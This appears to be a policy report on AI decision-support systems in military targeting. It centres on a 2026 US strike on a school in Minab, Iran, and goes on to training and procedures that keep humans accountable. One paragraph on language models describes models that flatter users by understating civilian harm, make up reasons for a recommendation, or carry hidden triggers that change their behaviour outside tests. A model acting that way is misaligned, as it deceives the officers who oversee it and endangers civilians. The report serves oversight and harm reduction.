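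The provincial governor put the strike at about 10.45, but witnesses put it later. In testimony collected by Airwars (2026), a teacher who was in the yard with preschool children said that the first missile hit the steps at around 11.16 and a second hit the building less than a minute later. Human Rights Watch later counted at least eight impact sites across the compound. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks at coordinates from hundreds of miles away, so the sailors who launched it could not see the yard. Only fresh surveillance could have stopped the attack at this stage, and people who thought the building was a naval facility had little reason to order any.

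Counts of the dead vary:

| Source | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as Cohen quotes them | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as the Post quotes them | at least 175 | "many" |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils and an unborn child |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |

Airwars has the most reliable count because its researchers identified 157 of the dead by name, using family trees and several independent reports. All the children it lists were 13 or younger. Early totals were higher partly because the explosions left many bodies unrecognisable. The prosecutor lowered the official figure from 168 to 156 after further investigation, including DNA tests, but Iran's football team still wore badges with the number 168 when it arrived at the World Cup. Estimates of the number injured range from 95 to 111.

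### How much did AI contribute?

In March, former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign told Albergotti that they blamed human analysts. They thought the compound had come from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that analysts had either missed the new walls or failed to get the school into the database. Much of this was inferred from how the military normally works, but the main point has held up well, because the false entry was already years old by 2026 and could have been made without AI.

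Albergotti goes further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it could have compared the pictures or searched the internet. That is true only if someone has set up the software to do so. The school stayed on the list even though the US military had Maven throughout the planning.

The Post reported that Maven suggested targets for the campaign, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who described Maven in similar terms. But a former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven had anything to do with the school, which had probably been on a target list already. Both accounts could be right, because the descriptions of Maven concern the campaign as a whole. Nobody has published what Maven displayed for the school or how high it ranked the building.

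Bloomberg's September report has the best-placed sources, officials who took part in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan, they named outdated intelligence, old satellite pictures, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. Maven let staff build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some people at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not do so for Minab. A Chinese state-television summary of the findings, Phoenix's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), also mentions this expectation but omits the staffing cuts. Neither summary supports Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI, because the officials listed AI as one cause among several and the Pentagon has not endorsed their account.

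If some staff did expect this of Maven and took the absence of an alert to mean that the data were sound, that was an error of omission. Palantir's reply to Bloomberg implies that they had no grounds for this. The company said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an obvious interest in saying so, and the statement concerns its duties more than what its software displayed. But it is quite compatible with Bloomberg's account, since a program can work as designed while its users believe that it does more. (After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.)

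The Pentagon has given no detailed account of Maven's part in the strike. Its general position, which Admiral Cooper stated in March, is that people make the final decision on what to shoot, so Maven does not select targets in the sense of deciding to attack them. This position is based on how the procedure is meant to work, and it would be true even if Maven had suggested every target on the list and the commanders had approved them all without reading the files.

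Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but carried it into operations at great speed and left fewer opportunities to verify it. This could plausibly have happened at Minab. If CSIS is right that Maven helped US forces strike ten times as many targets on the first day as they could have before, without it they would have struck about 100. They would presumably have started with the high-level targets, which analysts had updated, and might not have reached the old entries for days. This is a guess, and a naval base so near the strait might have been among the first 100 anyway.

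If CNN's account is correct, senior commanders overrode an accurate warning in the databases, which is a different failure from an operator being misled by a machine. Teaching those commanders about automation bias would have done little good, because on this point they should have trusted the software more. Another human approval would not have helped either if the person giving it was under the same pressure to produce targets.

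It is harder to say what the operators knew. CNN's sources describe warnings from the databases, while Bloomberg's describe staff who were waiting for a warning from Maven. Both accounts can be true if the databases' warnings did not appear on Maven's screen, in which case the commanders may have known about a problem that the operators could not see. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which also draws on CNN, places the alerts inside the Pentagon's "target-development platform". If that platform is Maven, the operators had the warning in front of them too. The system's logs could probably settle this.

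### An inquiry without a report

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two phases of the battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit and how badly, and their findings also pointed to an American strike. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported on 11 March that a formal investigation had begun. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named.

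The general's findings reached Central Command in April. In June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as in its final stages, and Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

Cohen then reported that nobody had ordered the third phase of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to establish what happened. Three sources said this phase almost always follows a noteworthy strike and that leaving it out was unprecedented. One attributed the omission to "damage control". A third-phase assessment in 2025 had undermined President Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and Hegseth later dismissed the DIA's director.

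A US official gave CNN a different reason, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third phase because it had to be free of any agency that might have had a role in the strike. This is a fair point about the DIA, which maintains the target database. But one of the sources replied that the two reviews could have run at the same time, and that the DIA's would have supplied evidence without deciding who was at fault. The official also said that the findings needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The outline of events since 2015 supports this, but it does not explain why even an unclassified summary should take so long.

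Secrecy may also have done harm during the war. Investigators had interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see the results. Commanders still choosing targets in Iran could have used those results to avoid the same mistake.

Trump first blamed Iran for the strike, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. In early summer he said he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible. By mid-July he said old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

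About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth and Cooper that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported further demands on 13 July. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information. Kaine asked for answers by 14 August, including who still had to sign the report and what criteria they were using to judge it.

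In September officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor, almost nine months after the strike. When an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and explain what had happened.

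## What do operators and commanders need to be taught?

Someone with no understanding of machine learning could have stopped the Minab strike by asking how old the record was and holding the target until an analyst had looked at a recent picture. Most of what the users of an AI-DSS need to learn is similarly practical: where the output comes from, when it tends to be wrong, how to check it and when to refuse. Armed forces have faced the same teaching problem with air-defence crews since the 1980s, and official inquiries into two disasters describe what those crews had and had not learned.

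### Patriot crews learned to trust the computer

The Patriot's computer sorts what its radar detects into classes such as aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. During the 2003 Iraq war, it misclassified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. US crews fired on both aircraft, which accounted for two of their 11 engagements in the war, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007). John Hawley is a US Army psychologist whose team investigated the accidents at the request of the general in charge of Army air defence.

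A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's computer misclassified targets, but neither the crews' training nor their written procedures included this information. Crews learned instead to react quickly, engage early and trust "the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with so little preparation.

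The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, added that the largely automatic way of operating suited heavy missile attacks, not the war the crews were in. They faced 9 enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. With so few real missiles, if the computer had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about 4 false alarms alongside the 9 real ones, and almost a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

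The loss of the F/A-18 also depended on how the launcher controls worked. After the Tornado accident, commanders had put the launchers on standby to allow a second look before firing. When a false missile track appeared, the officer in charge at battalion level, who was responsible for that second look, ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires by itself, so the order removed the second look. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, says the officer either did not know this about automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

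The Army then added similar incidents to its courses and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make the courses much longer, and crew members still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley reports that crews made the same kinds of mistakes in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. A decade after the accidents, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still judged the training inadequate for complex engagements.

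### What Aegis displayed in 1988

The official inquiry into the USS Vincennes's downing of Iran Air Flight 655 does not support the way writers often present it, as the opposite case, in which the machine was right and people overruled it. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that nobody had ever advertised the Aegis combat system as able to identify an aircraft's type, which was a job for people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) nevertheless says that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, and the later West Point study repeats this.

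Aegis correctly recorded the plane's position, speed and altitude, and showed it climbing steadily. It also picked up a civilian transponder code, which proved little because Iranian military aircraft sometimes used such codes too. The label "F-14" came from a sailor who used a separate console to query the plane's transponder and received a code that the crew associated with Iranian fighters. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the signal came from another aircraft, on the ground at the airport. The console did not follow a moving plane, so the operator had to re-aim it by hand. The crew then entered the airliner into the system as an F-14, turning a guess into what one reviewing general called an "authoritative identification". At Minab, a similar error lasted longer because it was in the target database, where a label that people had once entered looked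 like the system's own finding.

The altitude is the clearest case of people contradicting the machine. A petty officer reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, and the officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on. A glance at that officer's own small display would have shown the plane climbing. The officer told the inquiry that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" who had been reliable before. The error came more from misplaced trust in colleagues than from distrust of a computer. The captain had less than a minute to make the final decision, using large screens that could not show altitude in real time, and all 290 people on the plane died.

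The Army and Navy did use automation differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several qualified sailors identify each track even when Aegis could do so automatically. But their evidence that the Navy trained sailors to be sceptical is a manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so the manual may reflect lessons learned from it.

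The inquiry gives better evidence of what the Vincennes crew had practised. The ship had the highest training ratings, but it had missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it left early. In another exercise, near the Philippines, the crew had to pick out 17 attacking aircraft from normal traffic, but they relied mainly on an encrypted transponder code that marks friendly military planes. Airliners do not carry that code, so the exercise probably taught the crew little about telling an airliner from a fighter. The captain had also reorganised the watch and left an inexperienced officer in the post that should have provided a double check.

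Training has to teach calibrated trust separately for each kind of output. Telling everyone to trust the machine more would have helped the Vincennes crew, who needed to believe an altitude reading, but harmed Patriot crews, who needed to doubt a classification. Telling everyone to trust it less would have had the opposite effect.

### Who needs to know what

People in different jobs need different knowledge, because each can stop a different kind of mistake.

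| Role | Needs to know | Should stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Where developers tested the system, how often it was wrong there, and the date and origin of each source | Local conditions differ from the tests, or a building's function rests on one old record |
| Lawyer | Where the civilian-harm estimate gets its population figures and what it omits | The figures are for another hour or season, or nobody has checked for protected sites |
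| Approving commander | How many errors to expect on a list, how long reviewers had, and what they could not check | Nobody can date the evidence, or the reviewers had no real chance to reject it |
| Technical staff | What each update changed, and how accurate the system now is on local data | Accuracy has fallen, or nobody has tested the new version |

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) uses overhead images of Houston, Russia and Germany to show why training data matter. A program that learned to find flooded buildings in Houston might do badly in Russia or Germany. An operator needs to know that the program was trained on Houston, but not how it adjusts its internal numbers.

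Operators and commanders should also be taught what a score refers to. Probasco and colleagues compare a screen that shows a 90 percent chance of an uprising with one that shows that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with the same three indicators. The second wording leads a user to ask how many cases there were and whether this one resembles them. A targeting display could show that analysts had confirmed 45 of the last 50 sites with a given pattern as depots. An operator who learned that all 50 were in another country would then have reason to doubt that the rate applies to the current site.

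Training needs separate lessons on language models. These models can generate made-up reasons for a recommendation that match what the user expects, so asking a model why it chose a target doesn't count as checking. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warn that a model may give users the answers they want, for example by understating civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. They also describe models that behave normally in tests but change when a hidden trigger appears. Operators can compare a casualty estimate with its sources, but they can't find a hidden trigger by reading the output more carefully. Hidden triggers therefore belong in the course for technical staff. Teaching operators about them might only cause a general unease that is hard to act on.

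Commanders need less detail about the software and more about the review. They should be taught to ask how many errors the reviewers found and which kinds of error the reviewers could not have found. If a team reports no errors in a list of 1,000 targets, it probably hasn't checked for them.

### Warnings and planted errors

The cheapest training is a briefing on the system's limits. Patriot crews didn't get even that. It might have helped them, but experiments suggest that a briefing alone is not enough.

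Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, asked 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults and let them check each diagnosis against the underlying readings. During training, some participants saw the software make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen the failures later checked more of the relevant readings, though participants overall still checked too little. Seeing the failures did not clearly reduce the number who followed a wrong diagnosis in the test.

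This experiment is the best-known support for planting errors in training, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. With about a dozen people in each group, it could have detected only a very large effect on wrong decisions. The result could also mean that people can open the right readings and still not notice that those readings contradict the software. Trainers would then have to teach people to recognize contradictions as well as to check the readings.

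More recent work also gives reason to doubt classroom teaching. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors who had each had 20 hours of teaching about AI. Half saw a language model's advice with errors planted in three of six cases, and half saw advice without errors. The doctors who saw the flawed advice scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. The study had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the teaching may have helped, but it clearly did not make the doctors immune to the errors. In the West Point results, background in AI also did not predict who followed wrong advice.

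The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot, which Hawley (2007) quotes, recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". If trainees know when an exercise on wrong advice will start, they will be looking for it. They should also work through a long run of correct recommendations before a wrong one appears, because people stop checking during such a run.

A course for targeting staff should plant several kinds of error, including some that are harder to catch than a lorry with the wrong label. One exercise could present a correct picture of a building, a high score and a ten-year-old database entry, with a newer map available only to those who ask for it. Another could leave out of the file any warning that there are flats upstairs. Trainers should mix these with correct recommendations that look odd, or officers will learn to reject anything unusual.

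Errors are much rarer in real work than in any practical exercise. Airport security deals with this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and telling the screener afterwards. A headquarters could do the same with false target files, but it would need a technical block to keep them from reaching weapons. A label saying "exercise" would be a poor safeguard when software can pass fire orders straight to artillery.

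### Skills that fade and software that changes

People who stop doing a task get worse at it and at judging whether a machine has done it well. After the 2003 accidents, an Army briefing said that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied" (*Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, Government Executive, 2003).

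*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) measured how well doctors at four Polish centres performed unaided before and after the centres introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop, but the doctors were experienced and the decline appeared within months.

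Ringquist and Thompson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, extend the worry to moral judgement. Both teach at the US Army's staff school, and they argue that officers learn to weigh hard choices by doing it, so a staff that keeps deferring to software may lose the ability even if the staff's decisions improve. Their argument draws on Aristotle and they offer no data, but it implies that a commander should sometimes have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage before seeing any recommendation.

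The usual remedy is regular practice without the system. Analysts could develop a few targets a month from unmarked pictures and original reports, then compare their work with the software's. This would maintain the skill of recognising a depot, which a reviewer needs to notice when the software has flagged something that isn't one. It wouldn't preserve the old capacity, since a cell of 20 cannot do by hand what 2,000 people once did. Simulators can help, but Hawley (2017) cautions that the extreme situations in which people most need to step in are also the hardest to simulate.

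Updates create a different problem, because an operator's experience with the old version may no longer apply. When DOT&E compared two versions of Patriot's software in 2013, the newer one performed better against some threats and worse against others. A crew told only that the new version was better would have trusted it too much against the threats it handled worse. A civilian example to avoid is Tesla's 2023 safety update for its driver-assistance system, which Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe as coming with a written summary that drivers could skip and no required training. Maven's users had a bigger change in 2026, when the Pentagon replaced the language model.

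After each update, technical staff could run the new version on a fixed set of local cases, list the cases where its answers changed, and give operators an hour of practice on them. Retraining everyone for days each time would be impractical. If accuracy had fallen on an important function, operators would lose access to it until they passed a new test.

### What armed forces teach now

By October 2024, nearly 60 countries supported the non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its training clause, which Kahn and colleagues quote in the West Point study, covers everyone who uses military AI or approves its use, so it applies to commanders as well as operators. It says they should "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce automation bias.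 But it sets no hours, content or test, so a government could claim to comply after providing very little training.

American officers get some general education in AI and data. All West Point cadets learn the basics of AI and of working with it, and the academy made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for 2024–2025. Ringquist and Thompson cite an Army guide to data for commanders and staffs, which lists automation bias among seven kinds of bias. Neither the West Point teaching nor the guide prepares an officer for the mistakes that a specific system makes.

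The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency comes closer with its GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) Responsible AI Training programme, or GREAT. Probasco and colleagues call it an early leader in qualifying and certifying users. They cite personal correspondence and do not describe the course or how its graduates perform.

It is less clear what Maven's users learn. The company engineers who taught the XVIII Airborne Corps in person can't do the same for 100,000 people. Officials have been much readier to announce the number of accounts than to say how many hours of instruction a new user gets, what the instruction covers or whether anyone has to pass a test. An account that can approve a target should require substantial training, even if one for managing supplies does not.

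Georgetown's CSET proposes that operators qualify before they use an AI-DSS, and that those involved in lethal operations pass an examination suited to their role. Probasco and colleagues want qualification to include classroom and practical parts, followed by frequent certification of whole units, because conditions change even when a unit's members stay the same. IAPS would extend training to commanders and technical staff. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also note that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover advisory systems, so it does not require training for them.

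The value of certification depends on the test. Hawley (2017) found that Patriot units before 2003 focused on certifying crews for duty and did too little to develop their skill. The Vincennes also sailed with top ratings. In both cases, the assessment rewarded routines people could rehearse. An examination for targeting staff would need cases they had not seen, including some in which the right answer is to refuse.

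### What training cannot fix

Some critics think the focus on operators misses the cause, which they see in how systems are designed and bought. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes brittle and opaque software as a design problem and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents to how the military buys and develops software. It also describes the destroyer USS John McCain's 2017 collision with a tanker, which killed 10 sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

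The critics are right about a good deal. An arrow on the captain's large screen showing that Flight 655 was climbing might have helped more than another month of drills. The Pentagon seems to have recognized this, since it planned to change the displays as well as test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Hawley, who spent decades trying to improve Patriot training, came to think that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. People are bad at watching for hours for a rare fault.

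Targeting staff are in a somewhat better position than an air-defence crew, which waits all day and then has a minute to decide. Except with urgent targets, they work through files and can stop to examine one. The greater danger for them is having to review target after target to meet a quota. No course will enable an analyst to check a building's history in 20 seconds, and a commander whose superiors want a full list by evening may not ask questions they know they should ask.

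Some things can still be changed after a system is fielded. A headquarters can lengthen the review, shorten the list or ask for a better display, and Palantir changed Maven after Minab. Training can also show which of these changes is needed. If one officer in ten misses a planted error, that officer needs more practice, but if nine in ten miss it after good training, the screen or the time limit is at fault, and retraining the officers would only shift the blame to them.

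### A course whose results could be measured

A week would be enough for a first trial with targeting staff. On Monday, instructors would present the system's accuracy in the local area for each kind of output and go through real mistakes. On Tuesday, participants would develop targets without the software. On Wednesday and Thursday, they would review recommendations with planted errors and get feedback after each one. Lawyers and commanders would join on Thursday to handle the files that the operators passed on. While an instructor playing a superior demanded more targets, they would have to decide which files to delay and explain the military disadvantage of waiting.

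The Friday test might consist of 40 new files, 10 of them wrong, in random order. Each officer would have 2 minutes for each of half the files and 20 minutes for each of the rest, which would take a little over seven hours. The examiners would count both the wrong targets the officer approved and the right ones the officer held. They need both numbers because an officer who holds 8 wrong targets and 2 right ones has done well, but one who holds all 10 wrong targets and 20 of the 30 right ones has mostly learned to hold targets. The software's logs would show which sources each officer opened, as in Bahner's experiment.

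To find out whether the course works, the force would pick half of the volunteers at random to take it first, then give everyone the same test before the other half starts. Suppose untrained officers catch 44 percent of the wrong targets, the rate in the study of teaching videos, and the course raises this to 60 percent. If each officer judges 10 wrong targets, and each officer's answers are only weakly correlated, about 30 officers in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The trial would take up 60 officers for a week, a small commitment for a system with 100,000 users.

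Analysts would probably catch a higher share of errors in the test than in real work, because a quarter of the test files are wrong. The files planted in daily work would give a more realistic figure. If one file in 100 is planted, an analyst who reviews 50 files a day would see one every two days, or about 30 in three months. Repeating the Friday test with new files after six months, and after any major update, would show how quickly the benefit fades.

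The two time limits would help settle the argument with the critics. If trained officers do much better than untrained ones when they have 20 minutes but no better when they have 2, the course has taught them something that the pace of work prevents them from using, and the commander has to slow that pace.

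## Which procedures keep a chain of responsibility?

If a commander wants officers to spend 20 minutes on each target, someone has to write that into their orders, or they will spend that time on the next target on the list. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written, mandatory sequence of steps for a recurring task. In targeting, a good SOP also preserves the chain of responsibility, an unbroken record of which named person made or approved each decision leading to a strike, and on what evidence. An investigator can use that record to trace a destroyed building back to the person who last judged what it was.

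Most US and NATO targeting procedures were written before Maven, for target files prepared by people. A headquarters that adopts an AI-DSS therefore has to decide where in those procedures to use the software's recommendations.

### The controls that already exist

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) contains the detailed American rules for preparing a target. Staff gather what they know about a target in an electronic folder, following standards for basic, intermediate and advanced development. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, pointed out that the chiefs used bold type to warn that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". An AI-DSS can propose the site and fill in much of the folder. The folder should mark every entry that software wrote until a person has confirmed it, so that later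 readers can tell a program's guess from an analyst's finding.

Under these standards, the command running the operation is responsible for ensuring that intelligence meets the commander's requirements, even when other agencies supply it. By that rule, Central Command could not leave the quality of its Minab file to whichever agency owned the database entry.

The standards also allow only organisations with a special code to create, update or delete controlled records in the official target database. Organisations with more limited permissions can send them a "data change request". So in 2016, an analyst who noticed that a naval building had become a school had a formal way to request a correction, if the analyst's organisation had those permissions. Public accounts of Minab do not say whether the analyst who noticed this in 2019 had them or tried to use them.

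Vetting and validation come next. Software can confirm in seconds that every field in the folder is filled in and that the coordinates agree. People add to this check only if they look outside the folder, for instance by comparing new images with old ones.

Staff also check the target against the no-strike list, which in American practice includes civilian schools. An AI-DSS can run this check on every target and search public maps for schools and clinics missing from the list. It should be able to place a hold on a site by itself, but only a named person should be able to lift the hold, because lifting it wrongly may get people killed, while a mistaken hold causes some delay.

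Collateral damage estimation predicts how many civilians a strike will hurt and how much civilian property it will damage. The US method has five levels. The staff first confirms the target and looks for civilian buildings nearby, then considers smaller weapons or different angles of attack, and at the last level estimates casualties. An AI-DSS can supply the building outlines, the blast radius and the population figures. But the method estimates harm around a target that the staff has already accepted as military. If that target is labelled "naval building", the people inside count as sailors, so even a perfect calculation would not have revealed the children at Minab.

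The estimate of civilian harm often also determines who approves the strike, because commanders delegate routine targets and keep those with high estimates for senior officers. If software underestimates the number of civilians, the file may go to a more junior officer than it should. A military lawyer who receives only a finished summary may also miss the error, because the lawyer can check whether the stated facts justify an attack but not whether they are true.

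NATO's targeting doctrine follows much the same six phases. The North Atlantic Council, on which every member government sits, approves the broad sets of targets for an operation. Each country still applies its own law and can refuse to take part in a strike. An officer called the "red card holder" exercises this veto. A Dutch or Danish officer might see Maven's label for a warehouse but lack clearance for the American report behind it. That officer can't use the veto properly, so the alliance should either share the report or treat the target as unverified.

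### A model procedure for one target

Suppose the software has just recommended the warehouse beside the rail yard as a target. In this invented example, the warehouse was a missile depot but may now hold only flour. The SOP here adds nine steps to the existing controls. Its times are guesses that a headquarters would need to replace with its own measurements.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Added time per target |
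|---|---|---|
| Record the software version and sources | Nobody can find other targets with the same fault | None, if automatic |
| Show the date of the newest evidence | An old record looks current | 1 minute |
| Require one independent source | Reviewers repeat a database error | 10 minutes if the source exists, otherwise hours or days |
| Have the operator judge before seeing the score | The score sways the operator | 4 minutes |
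| Name the approver | A target goes through without anyone really deciding | 2 minutes |
| Require a written reason to override a warning | Someone dismisses a warning with a click | 5 minutes, for perhaps one target in five |
| Limit volume and time | Reviews get shorter as lists get longer | None, but some targets wait |
| Log everything | Investigators cannot reconstruct the decision | None, if automatic |
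| Review afterwards | The same mistake recurs | 30 minutes, for one target in ten |

These steps take about 18 minutes per target before a strike if the independent source already exists. For 1,000 targets, they would take about 300 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 38 people.

**Version and sources.** The file should record which versions of the detection program and language model produced the recommendation, with what settings and from which sources. Suppose technicians discover on Thursday that Monday's update labels grain stores as depots. With this record, they can find the 40 affected targets in a minute instead of rechecking the whole list. The evidence for this step is the Iraqi case, where Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether a deadly strike was among those that AI had supported. The technology should make such records easy to keep. Slides from the Department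 of Defense's *Apps for Decision Advantage* (2024) list tracked updates as a benefit of the new targeting method, and not knowing who made a change, or why, as a flaw of the old one.

The target file needs to give the date of the evidence for each claim separately. A warehouse's location may come from yesterday's picture, while the belief that it holds missile parts comes from 2016. The date of the last review is not an adequate substitute. Reviewers revalidated the Minab school several times, and a "last reviewed" date would have made the file look current after each review.

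The software should lock a file once the evidence of a site's function passes an age limit. Displaying the date isn't enough, since commanders reportedly approved the Minab strike despite alerts that the intelligence was old. The age limit could be 30 days for a warehouse in a town and longer for a runway, which is hard to convert to another use.

**An independent source.** The operator can test a source's independence by asking whether it would still indicate a depot if the database entry were false. A fresh photograph of missile crates passes this test, but a 2022 intelligence report that took its description from the database fails, even though it has a different author and a later date. Language models make this check more necessary, because a fluent summary can cite five reports that all go back to one entry. Adding reviewers is no substitute for an independent source, because reviewers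 who use the same database share its errors and catch almost nothing new. This step also takes the most resources.

**Judging before seeing the score.** Before the software shows its label and score, the operator writes down what the building is, who uses it and how certain they are. The software flagged every site in the queue, so the headquarters should mix in some that it did not flag to keep the operator from knowing the answer in advance.

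Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives some idea of how strongly a recommendation can influence people. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, and half had an aid that told them when to respond to a gauge or a point on the map. It was right most of the time, but six of its prompts contradicted the instruments, which the students knew were always accurate. On average they followed 3.9 of the six wrong prompts, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. In six other events the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, while those without it missed 0.2.

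The students thought the aid gave correct instructions about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so knowing that software makes mistakes did not protect them. They were also steering a moving symbol with a joystick and had only ten seconds for each gauge, conditions closer to air defence than to reading a target file. An analyst with 20 minutes should do better. But the missed events are a reason to make the operator answer "who else could be inside?" for every building, even when the software shows no warning.

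**One named officer approves each target** and types a sentence describing the target and the evidence for it. This prevents a commander from approving 200 targets with one signature. Screen design matters too. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability can erode when software weakens the user's sense of being a moral agent.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told groups of students doing a similar flight task that they would have to answer for different aspects of their work. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. This suggests that it matters what people must answer for. An officer whose superior asks only how many targets are ready is accountable for output, not for the accuracy of decisions.

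There is less evidence than frequent citation might suggest. Wilkins cites the experiment in a thesis as showing that accountability improves performance, but also notes how little research covers accountability in people's work with automation. *Automation Bias*, an earlier study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. The pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. The same could be true of officers. A signature is still worth the two minutes it takes because it creates a record, even if it doesn't make officers more vigilant.

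An officer who wants to proceed despite a warning has to state what would be lost by waiting and what else the staff has done to verify the target. Putting a target on hold should take one click and no explanation, so that stopping is always easier than going ahead.

If half the files carry warnings, officers will paste the same sentence into all of them. To discourage this, each override should cover one target, and once overrides exceed, say, 5 percent of a list, the whole list should go to the next commander up. No experiment with targeting staff seems to have tested these rules, so the main support for them is what happened at Minab.

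**Limits on volume and time.** The limit on targets depends on the staff available. Of the 18 minutes each target takes, the analysts use 16 and the commander 2. Twelve analysts working eight hours can prepare 360 targets, but one commander can approve only 240 in the same time. The daily limit is therefore 240, and adding analysts won't raise it. The headquarters can appoint more approving officers or accept a shorter list. Without a written limit, people tend to spend less time on each target.

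**Logs and later review.** The log should show which sources each person opened, for how long, what they wrote and what they rejected. Someone outside the command should hold a copy that the command cannot alter. Officers may stop writing down their doubts if they expect every note to reach a prosecutor. Civil aviation deals with this problem through confidential reports of honest mistakes, which NASA collects from American pilots. Accidents and deliberate violations go through other channels.

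A reviewer then re-examines one target in ten, chosen at random, including targets that officers refused. Every strike with a credible report of civilian harm also gets a review. If the warehouse held flour, the review isn't finished until somebody has sent the data change request and the database's owner has answered it.

### When the target will not wait

A strike on a launcher that is preparing to fire can't wait 18 minutes. For these cases, the SOP needs a shorter procedure in which the software records its version and sources, someone checks live video instead of the separate source, and a named officer approves the strike. This may take two minutes. To compensate for the shorter checks, somebody reviews every such strike within a day, rather than one in ten.

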